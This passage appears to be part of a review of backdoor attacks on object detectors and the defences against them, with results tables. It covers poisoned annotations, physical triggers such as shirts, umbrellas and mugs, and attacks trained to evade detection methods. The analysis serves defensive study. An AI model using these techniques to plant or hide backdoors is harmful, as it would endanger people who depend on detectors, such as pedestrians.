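The cloaking study found Faster R-CNN more resistant than one-stage detectors, but Chan and colleagues had found it less resistant to disappearance attacks. In both studies, the attacker controlled only the data.

The retests in *BadDet+* help to explain the conflict because they contain both patterns. These are the shares of objects hidden by pasted triggers in fixed positions:

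| Attack on the training data | COCO, FCOS | COCO, Faster R-CNN | Signs, FCOS | Signs, YOLOv5 | Signs, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations deleted | 35.1% | 39.7% | 59.0% | 65.1% | 4.2% |
| Boxes shrunk to zero | 28.7% | 44.4% | 61.9% | 65.3% | 4.0% |

Faster R-CNN was slightly easier to attack than FCOS on COCO but almost immune on traffic signs. The trigger pattern and the definition of success were the same on both datasets, so they don't explain the reversal.

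They may still explain part of the difference between Chan's study and the cloaking study. A T-shirt covers much more of a person than Chan's small chessboard, which could be why YOLOv3 learned the shirt so well. Chan's team also counted a person as hidden when the box's confidence fell below 0.5, which could affect two detectors differently if one usually gives lower scores. But all the detectors in the cloaking study learned from the same shirt, so the choice of trigger alone does not explain Faster R-CNN's poor result there.

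The poisoning rate is a more promising explanation. Chan's team poisoned 20% of the images, while Ma's team poisoned 3% for Faster R-CNN. Chan's attack also hid far fewer objects from Faster R-CNN when the team poisoned only 1% of the images, but the team did not report results at that rate for YOLOv3, so it's unclear whether the ranking would have changed.

The rate cannot be the whole explanation either. For the attacks in the table, Dunnett's team used the rates from the original studies, including 5% for Luo's. At this fairly low rate, Faster R-CNN was no more resistant than FCOS on COCO. On traffic signs, raising the rate did not make the attacks reliable.

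The dataset therefore also matters. Many traffic signs are small and overlap few anchors, so the RPN would sample unannotated objects even more rarely. FCOS would not miss these examples because it trains on every position. The sign dataset is also much smaller than COCO. Dunnett's team describes 50 images as about 2% of it, which implies roughly 2,500 training images, compared with COCO's 118,000. A test would need to vary object size and dataset size independently to separate these causes.

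Faster R-CNN thus resists attacks in some settings, especially attempts to hide traffic signs through poisoned data alone. Developers cannot rely on this resistance in general, because Chan's results show that data poisoning can hide people from Faster R-CNN, and Ma's and Dunnett's teams overcame its resistance by changing the loss.

### Umbrellas, mugs and overlapping objects

Other teams have tried to make triggers more practical by using everyday objects or the way objects appear together. They make very different assumptions about the attacker:

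| Attack | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Detectors with reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust backdoor attack (2023) | data and training | T-shirt | YOLOv5 |
| CIS-BA (2025) | annotations only | person holding an umbrella overhead | YOLOv3, YOLOv8 |
| DETOUR (2026) | data and training | mug | DETR |
| Phantom (2026) | data and training | two overlapping objects | YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv11, YOLOv12 |

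In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), Qian, Ji and colleagues identified fixed trigger size as the main reason earlier backdoors often failed in front of a camera. A trigger on a person's clothes appears smaller when the person is farther away. Their robust backdoor attack scales the trigger with the object's box, and its training also includes disturbances that imitate difficult light and weather.

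Qian and colleagues report higher success in digital images, a virtual world and real scenes. Ma and colleagues say their filmed tests mostly show one person at a time. They also did not check whether a shirt with the same pattern in another colour would activate the backdoor. Their result is therefore weaker evidence of how the attack would work in crowded streets than the later cloaking study.

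In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) assume a much weaker attacker, who can change annotations but cannot edit images or influence training. The attacker could be a dishonest worker at a company that labels photographs. The trigger is a relation between two objects that already appear in the dataset. Whenever a person holds an umbrella overhead, the attacker either labels the person as a stop sign or deletes the person's box.

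The team found 1,779 suitable images in COCO's training set, which gave a poisoning rate of 1.5%. They then tested the detectors on nine videos with 17,100 frames. In six videos with varied light, distance and angle, both attacks succeeded in an average of 98.8% to 99.7% of frames. When the umbrella's position also varied, the averages were 95.4% to 98.0%.

In YOLOv3's coarser output grid, the cells at the person's position responded to the umbrella. The team saw no such response in a finer grid, probably because its cells cover too little of the image to include both objects.

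When a person and an umbrella were both present but not in the chosen relation, YOLOv8 still changed the person's class in 3.9% of frames on average and in 11.0% in one video. Most of these errors occurred when the umbrella was near the limit of the allowed positions. Success became stable only above a poisoning rate of 0.9%, so the attack needs a scene that is common enough in the dataset to reach that rate.

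CIS-BA is the most worrying of these attacks for anyone who buys annotations, because every photograph is genuine. Zhao and colleagues did not test it on a region-based detector. Faster R-CNN could in principle learn the same relation, since its RoI features also contain information from outside the person's box. But it was resistant to deleted annotations in other tests, so the near-perfect YOLO results may not carry over.

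In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how the trigger's position affects a backdoor in DETR. They trained the model with a conventional patch in one corner of the image, as in BadNets. Averaged over six attack goals, the backdoor worked in 94.4% of cases when the patch was in the same corner during testing, but in only 20.5% when they moved it across the whole image. This supports Dunnett's criticism that tests with one trigger position can greatly overstate how well an attack works.

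DETOUR uses photographs of a mug from many angles and inserts them into training images at different sizes and positions. Its success rate averaged 91.4% across the whole image. The attacker needs full control of training and poisons 30% of the images to change an object's class and 70% to make objects disappear. The main results come from mugs pasted into COCO images rather than photographs of scenes containing a real mug, although Liu and colleagues call the attack practical.

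*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses the overlap between two objects as the trigger. In one outdoor demonstration, the detector labels a person as a "pizza" when their box overlaps a car's by a certain amount. In another, it fails to detect the person. The attack changes both the annotations and the loss to influence how non-maximum suppression (NMS) chooses between overlapping boxes.

Success rates for four YOLO versions range from 78.5% to 89.2% on COCO and from 90.7% to 98.0% on VOC. The supplement to *Phantom* describes the outdoor effect as stable across viewpoints and distances, but the attack as very sensitive to the trigger's size and location. It gives no success rates for the outdoor demonstrations, which therefore show only that the effect is possible.

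Phantom does not work on DETR, which has no NMS. Faster R-CNN uses NMS and so lacks this protection, but the supplement contains no success rates for it. The results for all four attacks come from one-stage detectors or DETR, so they are weak evidence of how often these triggers would work on a region-based detector.

Triggers can also be invisible to ordinary cameras. *Physical Backdoor* describes attacks on thermal infrared detectors. The trigger's temperature strongly affects whether these attacks succeed. The highest success rate in digital tests was 98.2%, and the researchers also tested the attack in two real-world settings.

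### Open-vocabulary detectors and deployed systems

Open-vocabulary detectors find objects from a text description, whereas Faster R-CNN detects only a fixed list of classes. The cloaking study, *BadDet+*, *CIS-BA* and *DETOUR* all used detectors with fixed lists, so their results do not show whether the same backdoors would work in an open-vocabulary detector, where a user could describe a person as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "someone in a blue shirt".

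The studies also provide no evidence that anyone has poisoned a detector in actual use. Researchers planted these backdoors in their own models, and *Phantom* states that its experiments targeted no deployed system. A real case could be hard to recognise, because a backdoored detector that misses a person in a particular shirt looks much like one that has made an ordinary mistake. Investigators would need the trained model, and preferably its training data, to tell the difference.

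## 2022 to 2026: ways to find or stop a planted backdoor

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training data, the trained model, or the images the model receives in use. Most published defences for detectors cover the last two. Detectors have far fewer published defences than image classifiers do, and many classifier defences work poorly on detectors.

### Why defences for classifiers fail on detectors

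STRIP, a defence for classifiers, blends each incoming picture with several clean ones. Blending changes the predicted label of a clean picture, but a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's class. Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP to Faster R-CNN by averaging STRIP's measure over all predicted boxes. With the false alarm rate set to 5%, it missed at least 30% of the triggered pictures in each of their four attacks (false objects, one object changing class, all objects changing class, and vanished objects).

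Averaging across boxes is probably one reason a backdoor is hard to notice. If a street photograph produces twenty boxes and the trigger affects one, that box contributes only a twentieth of the average. A pedestrian hidden by the trigger is even harder to notice, because there is no box to carry a suspicious label.

Other defences examine the model itself, often by searching for a small pattern that turns any picture into one class. This takes ten searches for a classifier with ten classes, but a COCO detector has 80 × 79 = 6,320 possible pairs of true and false class. The trigger can also be anywhere in the image, and a disappearance attack has no false class to search for. Chan's team adds that these methods assume one simple network, while Faster R-CNN consists of several modules. They also tried one-pixel signature, which classifies a whole model as clean or backdoored. On 30 detectors,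 half of them backdoored, it was right about 17, little better than guessing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, tested STRIP and three other classifier defences against seven attacks. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Faster R-CNN and COCO, the four defences had average AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.60. Three of the defences alter the whole image in the same way, although the objects fill only a small part of it.

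Defences that clean the image can destroy the details that a detector needs to place its boxes. *ODPure* reports a test of ZIP, a cleaning method for classifiers, on a YOLOv5 detector with a class-change backdoor. ZIP lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 94.6% to 2.8%, but it left the detector's mAP at 30.6%, compared with 52.8% for a clean detector.

### Checking the training data and the source of the weights

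Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues wrote *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. They recommend checking provenance, the record of where each image, annotation and weight file came from and who could have changed it, along with filtering inputs and monitoring the model in use. They also concede that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and pre-trained models it relies on.

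Some large datasets are only lists of files on many different servers. Reese and colleagues cite a 2023 conference talk by Will Pearce, who pointed out that an attacker could buy an expired web domain from such a list and replace the images there. Developers would keep downloading from an address they trust. A hash of each image, recorded when the dataset was first assembled, would expose the swap but not any earlier poisoning.

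Weights carry similar risks even when the publisher is honest. Researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws in the Hugging Face platform that gave them access to other customers' public and private models. An attacker with the same access might alter the weights, which is a reason to check the publisher's signature as well as the name on the download page. Insiders can bypass this check because they may be able to change the data or the weights before anyone signs them.

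Retraining a downloaded model of doubtful origin on clean images is a poor substitute for getting the model from a trusted source. In Chan's tests, retraining removed most of the class changes but left most of the backdoors that create false objects or make real ones disappear.

An annotation audit compares a sample of the training annotations with a fresh set made independently. It could reveal deleted or added boxes and false classes, including the mislabelled people with umbrellas in *CIS-BA*. It would not reveal an attack that leaves the annotations correct. Auditors should also view the images at the size the network receives, because the attack in *TransCAB* changes an image's content when the software shrinks it.

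The size of the audit depends on the poisoning rate. If a share p of the images is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n images contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image in a sample, an auditor needs 14 images at the 20% poisoning rate of Chan's disappearance attack, 199 at the 1.5% rate in *CIS-BA*, and about 2,140 at the 0.14% rate in *TransCAB*. But the auditor needs several poisoned images to see what their errors have in common.

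These numbers are calculated, not measured in tests. TrojAI excluded methods that search a dataset for poisoned examples because its scenario was an organisation that receives a finished model and may never see the training data. The tests of detector defences described below also start with a finished model or the images it receives, so they do not measure how many poisoned annotations a human auditor would find.

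### ODSCAN reconstructs the trigger

Someone who has only the finished model can try to work out the trigger from it, a method called trigger inversion. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes how this works for classifiers. The defender takes a few clean images and uses optimisation to find one change that moves them all into a chosen class. In simplified form, the search looks for the pattern t that minimises

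average loss for the chosen class + σ · size of t

A larger σ favours smaller patterns. Making a model label every picture "dog" normally requires a large change to the pictures, so if a small patch is enough, the model may have a backdoor. *BEAGLE* warns that an inversion method that finds one kind of trigger may miss another.

ODSCAN (2024) adapts trigger inversion to detectors. It reduces the number of searches by assuming that the trigger affects nearby objects and changes one particular class into another. It also assumes that the trigger is a solid-colour patch and adjusts the colour step by step to strengthen the suspected effect. The defender needs the model's weights and, according to Zhang and colleagues, its training data.

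According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds of the TrojAI programme. Their judgement covers several kinds of AI model, including object detectors. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but lost much of its effectiveness on large models.

Under the programme's general test procedure, research teams submitted their scanning software in sealed packages, and the US standards institute NIST ran it on hidden models in virtual machines without network access. This kept the teams from inspecting the test models by hand or adjusting their software to them.

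Even an accurate scanner can produce many false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded detectors have a backdoor and a scanner misclassifies about 6% of each group. It would find nine of the ten but also flag 59 clean detectors, so only about one flagged model in seven would really have a backdoor. Some clean models also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans", shortcuts learned from clean data, such as associating cows with grass.

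In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ODSCAN on a different kind of attack, one that affects the whole image. They trained 288 detectors, a quarter of them clean and the rest with one of three backdoors: Chan's attack that changes the class of every object, and the two versions of Detector Collapse, Sponge and Blinding. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, and running its optimisation for 100 steps instead of 30 made no difference.

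These attacks violate ODSCAN's assumptions. Sponge has no single false class, and the other two affect objects of every class. Many common triggers, such as Chan's chessboard, also break its assumption that the trigger is one solid colour. Wang's team, which was presenting a rival method, also tested ODSCAN against Chan's other three attacks on VOC and on two more detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR. Its mean AUROC over these new settings was 0.58. ODSCAN therefore seems unreliable on kinds of trigger and attack it wasn't designed for.

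### Module inconsistency analysis compares the RPN with the head

Module inconsistency analysis (MIA), another method from 2024, uses a feature that only two-stage detectors have. The RPN and the detection head both make predictions about each proposal, and MIA measures how much their predictions differ. It flags the model if the average difference is above a threshold.

The idea suits attacks that affect one module more than the other, such as those that change only class labels, which the RPN does not use. An attack that corrupts both modules in the same way may cause no unusual disagreement between them.

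Wang and colleagues tested MIA on their Faster R-CNN models. On VOC, it found 16 of the 18 backdoored detectors that change the class of every object and wrongly flagged 3 of 18 clean ones. On COCO, it found 15 but also flagged 12 clean detectors, so nearly half of its warnings were false.

MIA missed every Sponge detector. Its AUROC was 0.00 on both datasets, which means that every backdoored model had a lower inconsistency score than every clean one. A test for unusually low scores would have separated the two groups perfectly, but a defender who does not know the attack cannot tell in advance whether high or low scores are suspicious.

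### Counting classes before NMS

Wang and colleagues' own method, DistScan, was published in August 2026. It looks at the boxes that a detector produces before NMS removes duplicates. A clean detector should predict each class about as often as the class occurs in its training data, and a backdoor can disturb these proportions even on images without the trigger. The procedure for Faster R-CNN is:

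1. Cut ten objects of each class out of clean photographs and resize them to a common size. This gives 200 crops for VOC and 800 for COCO.
2. Run the detector on the crops and collect its predictions before NMS, discarding those with a score below 0.0005.
3. Count the predictions for each class and convert the counts to shares.
4. Compare these shares with the share of each class in the training annotations, and flag the model if the difference exceeds a threshold.

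The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If B is the list of predicted shares, R the list of training shares and M the average of the two, then

JS = ½ · Σ B · log(B / M) + ½ · Σ R · log(R / M)

where each sum runs over the classes. Suppose the training objects are 50% people, 30% cars and 20% dogs. A detector that predicts 48%, 31% and 21% has a divergence of 0.0002. One that predicts 70%, 20% and 10% has a divergence of 0.022, about a hundred times as much.

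These are the results for Faster R-CNN, with 18 backdoored models in each row:

| Backdoor | Dataset | Found by MIA | Found by DistScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge (floods the image with false boxes) | VOC | 0 | 17 |
| | COCO | 0 | 15 |
| Blinding (hides everything) | VOC | 14 | 18 |
| | COCO | 10 | 16 |
| All objects change class | VOC | 16 | 15 |
| | COCO | 15 | 18 |

DistScan found 99 of the 108 models and flagged none of the clean Faster R-CNN detectors. In additional tests with Chan's other attacks and two more architectures, its mean AUROC was 0.87.

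The main results are probably too optimistic. Wang's team chose each method's threshold to maximise its accuracy on the same models they tested it on. They also seem to have chosen a separate threshold for each attack, because the number of clean models MIA flagged varied between attacks even though the clean models were the same. A real defender has no labelled backdoored models to tune on and does not know which attack to expect. The team also describes a more realistic way to set the threshold, using only clean models. The team's AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on the Faster R-CNN models in the table does not depend on the threshold.

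The test also included only strong backdoors, because Wang and colleagues discarded every model whose mAP on triggered images stayed above 5%. A weaker backdoor might change the class shares less.

Small changes in the procedure can greatly reduce accuracy. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising the minimum score from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered average accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%, and using randomly chosen whole photographs instead of crops lowered it to 68.5%. The useful signal apparently lies in predictions too weak for the detector to report, which are easily lost.

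DistScan needs the class counts of the training data, but not the model's weights. If the model's supplier also provides those counts, an attacker could falsify them. A developer who trained on poisoned data could count the classes directly, but the count would include the false annotations.

### What to do with a flagged model

None of these scans repairs the model. TrojAI's second phase also studied how to remove backdoors, and Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. The methods they tested can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be sure it is gone. A developer whose object detector is flagged can train a new one from trusted data and weights, or keep using the flagged one and check incoming images.

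### Detector Cleanse tests each predicted box

Chan and colleagues published Detector Cleanse together with their attacks in 2022. For each predicted box, it blends that part of the image with 100 pieces of clean objects, one at a time, and runs the detector again. It then calculates the average entropy of the class probabilities:

entropy = −Σ p · log p

Entropy is low when one class dominates and high when several classes are about equally likely. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 give 0.52. A trigger that produces a false "person" still does so despite the blending, so the entropy stays unusually low. A disappearance trigger weakens the correct class without replacing it, which makes the entropy unusually high.

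The defender estimates the normal entropy range from clean objects. In the main test on Faster R-CNN and VOC, the range was centred on 0.51, and Chan's team tried several widths. When the range extends 0.3 on each side, Detector Cleanse flags an image if any box has an entropy below 0.21 or above 0.81.

They tested 500 clean and 500 triggered images for each attack. For false objects, they report an accuracy of 91.0%, misses of 4.1% and false alarms of 4.9%. These add up to 100%, which suggests that all three are shares of the 1,000 images. If the errors were shares of each half, the accuracy would be 95.5%. The true rates within each group would then be twice the published ones:

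| Effect | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False object appears | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| One object changes class | 12.4% | 10.4% |
| Object vanishes | 15.4% | 10.0% |

For the attack that changes all objects, the overall accuracy was 82.6%.

A rough calculation supports the higher false-alarm rates. The chosen width is about two standard deviations, so if entropy follows a normal distribution, about 4.6% of ordinary boxes fall outside the range. VOC images average 2.3 objects, so if the boxes are independent, the chance that at least one falls outside is 1 − 0.954²·³, or about 10%. COCO images average 7.7 objects, which raises the chance to about 30%. Detector Cleanse may therefore produce far more false alarms in crowded scenes.

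The amount of computation also grows with the number of objects, since an image with ten boxes needs 1,000 blended versions. Disappearance attacks are also harder to detect because Detector Cleanse needs a predicted box to test. It can work if the backdoor only lowers the box's confidence, but not if a pedestrian has no box at all.

Zhang and colleagues retested Detector Cleanse on Faster R-CNN and COCO against seven attacks and found an average AUROC of only 0.63. They had a competing method, which could explain part of the drop, but so could the larger number of objects in COCO images. They also object that Detector Cleanse requires detailed knowledge of the attack. This objection seems too strong, because the rule described here flags both low and high entropy.

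### TRACE changes the background and adds a stop sign

TRACE, the method from Zhang's team, needs only the detector's final output and some public images. It combines two tests, one for false objects and one for missing ones.

The first test blends the image faintly with 30 different backgrounds and measures how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. Detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in a car changes when the road starts to look like a forest. A detector that has learned to label a trigger as a "person" does so regardless of context, so its confidence hardly changes. Confidence is also stable for some legitimate objects, especially stop signs, which all look alike. To avoid flagging these, TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures of their class and ignores close matches.

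The second test uses the same property. TRACE pastes small stop signs at random positions, in 50 rounds. On a clean image, the detector recognises them almost everywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, its confidence in the pasted sign drops sharply, but recovers when the sign covers the trigger. Covering the trigger can also make a hidden object reappear. Large variation across positions is therefore suspicious.

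The final score is

TRACE = S(variation across positions) − S(variation across backgrounds)

where S is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1 and keeps the order. TRACE flags an image if its score is above a threshold. With a threshold of zero, this simply means that the first variation is larger than the second. Zhang and colleagues report that even this untuned rule did better than Detector Cleanse with its best thresholds.

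On Faster R-CNN and COCO, TRACE had an average AUROC of 0.85 across the seven attacks. It performed worse on triggers made of ordinary objects. With YOLOv5 on COCO, its AUROC was lowest, at 0.82, for an attack that uses two natural objects together as the trigger, compared with 0.97 for the Detector Collapse attack.

TRACE runs the detector about 80 times per image. The original Faster R-CNN took about 0.2 seconds per image, so 80 runs in sequence would have taken about 16 seconds. Faster hardware and parallel processing would shorten this time, but the total computation would still be about 80 times that of a single run.

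Zhang's team also tested an attacker who knows TRACE and controls the training. This attacker adds a term to the loss that makes triggered images respond to both tests much as clean ones do. A larger weight on this term hides the trigger better but weakens the backdoor:

| Effect | AUROC, small weight | ASR, small weight | AUROC, large weight | ASR, large weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object appears | 0.94 | 97.5% | 0.62 | 73.3% |
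| One object changes class | 0.93 | 94.7% | 0.61 | 68.1% |
| Object vanishes | 0.85 | 89.3% | 0.59 | 58.3% |

The results do not support the team's description of TRACE as resistant to such attacks. With the large weight, TRACE was only slightly better than guessing, while most of the attacks still worked. For disappearance, a medium weight was even better for the attacker, with an AUROC of 0.58 and an ASR of 75.2%. The attacker must control training to add the extra loss term, so someone who only supplies data could not use this method.

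### ODPure repairs the image

Detector Cleanse and TRACE only flag an image, which leaves a car without usable detections for that moment. ODPure, from September 2026, also works at run time, but it tries to remove the trigger's effect and return correct boxes. It treats every image the same way and does not decide whether a trigger is present:

1. Make 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths.
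2. Restore each copy with a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned what natural images look like.
3. Run the detector on all 45 restored copies and pool the boxes.
4. Group boxes of the same class that lie close together, and discard groups with too few members. The minimum is set at 10.
5. Keep the box with the highest confidence in each remaining group.

For example, suppose the detector finds a real car in 40 copies and a false person in 6. The method keeps the car and discards the person. A hidden pedestrian can reappear if the trigger is destroyed in enough copies and the resulting boxes agree. The method depends on some kinds of damage disrupting triggers more than real objects.

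The restoration step is essential. In a test of a disappearance attack on YOLOv5 with VOC, the full method lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 96.5% to 20.8%. Without restoration, the ASR was still 88.2%, and mAP fell from 71.6% to 51.5%.

*ODPure* also reports tests with two triggers chosen to defeat it. A plain white patch has little texture for the damage to destroy, and a picture of a Poké Ball might look to the diffusion model like a real object worth restoring. These are the ASRs that remained on Faster R-CNN after the defence:

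| Effect | Dataset | Chessboard | Poké Ball | White patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class changes | VOC | 17.4% | 46.0% | 72.6% |
| | COCO | 16.3% | 34.9% | 70.9% |
| Object vanishes | VOC | 18.9% | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| | COCO | 28.0% | 21.3% | 38.5% |
| False object appears | VOC | 0.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| | COCO | 0.0% | 12.0% | 51.2% |

ODPure stopped the chessboard trigger from producing any false objects. It also kept mAP close to that of a clean Faster R-CNN (47.0% versus 49.7% in the class-change test on COCO). ODPure was much less effective against the white patch. The paper claims that it still cut the ASR by more than 60%, but the largest cut in the paper's results is about 56%, for disappearance on COCO. For class changes on Faster R-CNN, the cut was less than 25%.

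Plain patches are not unusual as triggers. In 2017, Gu's team photographed a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note as the trigger, and Luo's disappearance attack used a white patch. ODSCAN looks for solid-coloured patches, so it might find some of the triggers that ODPure handles worst, but neither set of results includes a test of the two together.

ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, nearly all of it for restoration, which is too slow for use in a moving car. The paper suggests using the method for offline safety checks and for cleaning datasets. Processing COCO's 118,000 training images would take about 20 days on one such card, and someone would still have to correct any false annotations.

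### Attack effects and informed attackers

The defences differ in the access they require and in how researchers have tested them:

| Defence | What the defender needs | Effects tested on Faster R-CNN | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | weights and training data | all four, in Wang's retest | not part of the retest |
| MIA | outputs of the RPN and the head | all four, in Wang's retest | not part of the retest |
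| DistScan | predictions before NMS, class counts, clean images | all four | not part of the main tests |
| Detector Cleanse | class probabilities, a few clean objects | all four | not part of the main tests |
| TRACE | final output, public images | all four | yes, with control of training |
| ODPure | final output, a diffusion model | false objects, class changes, disappearance | yes, but only through the choice of trigger |

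A method listed in the table for an effect may not stop it reliably. ODSCAN is listed for all four effects but found none of the detectors that change every object's class. Run-time methods need different evidence to catch false objects and vanished ones, so TRACE needs two tests and Detector Cleanse checks for both low and high entropy.

In both tests, informed attackers made the defence much weaker. The ODPure test was fairly mild, because its attacker only picked a different trigger and did not train the backdoor to survive the 45 kinds of damage. An attacker who controls training could try to train a backdoor to evade DistScan by penalising any shift in the class shares on clean images. It is not known whether the backdoor would survive that penalty.

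The tests also provide little evidence about triggers in front of a real camera. The main results for Detector Cleanse, TRACE and ODPure come from edited benchmark images, and ODPure's "physical-world" trigger is a picture of a Poké Ball added to them. The main tests of TRACE, DistScan and ODPure do not include BadDet+ or the filmed T-shirt. A shirt covers much more of a person than a 15-pixel patch, so blur or a pasted stop sign may affect the shirt trigger much less.
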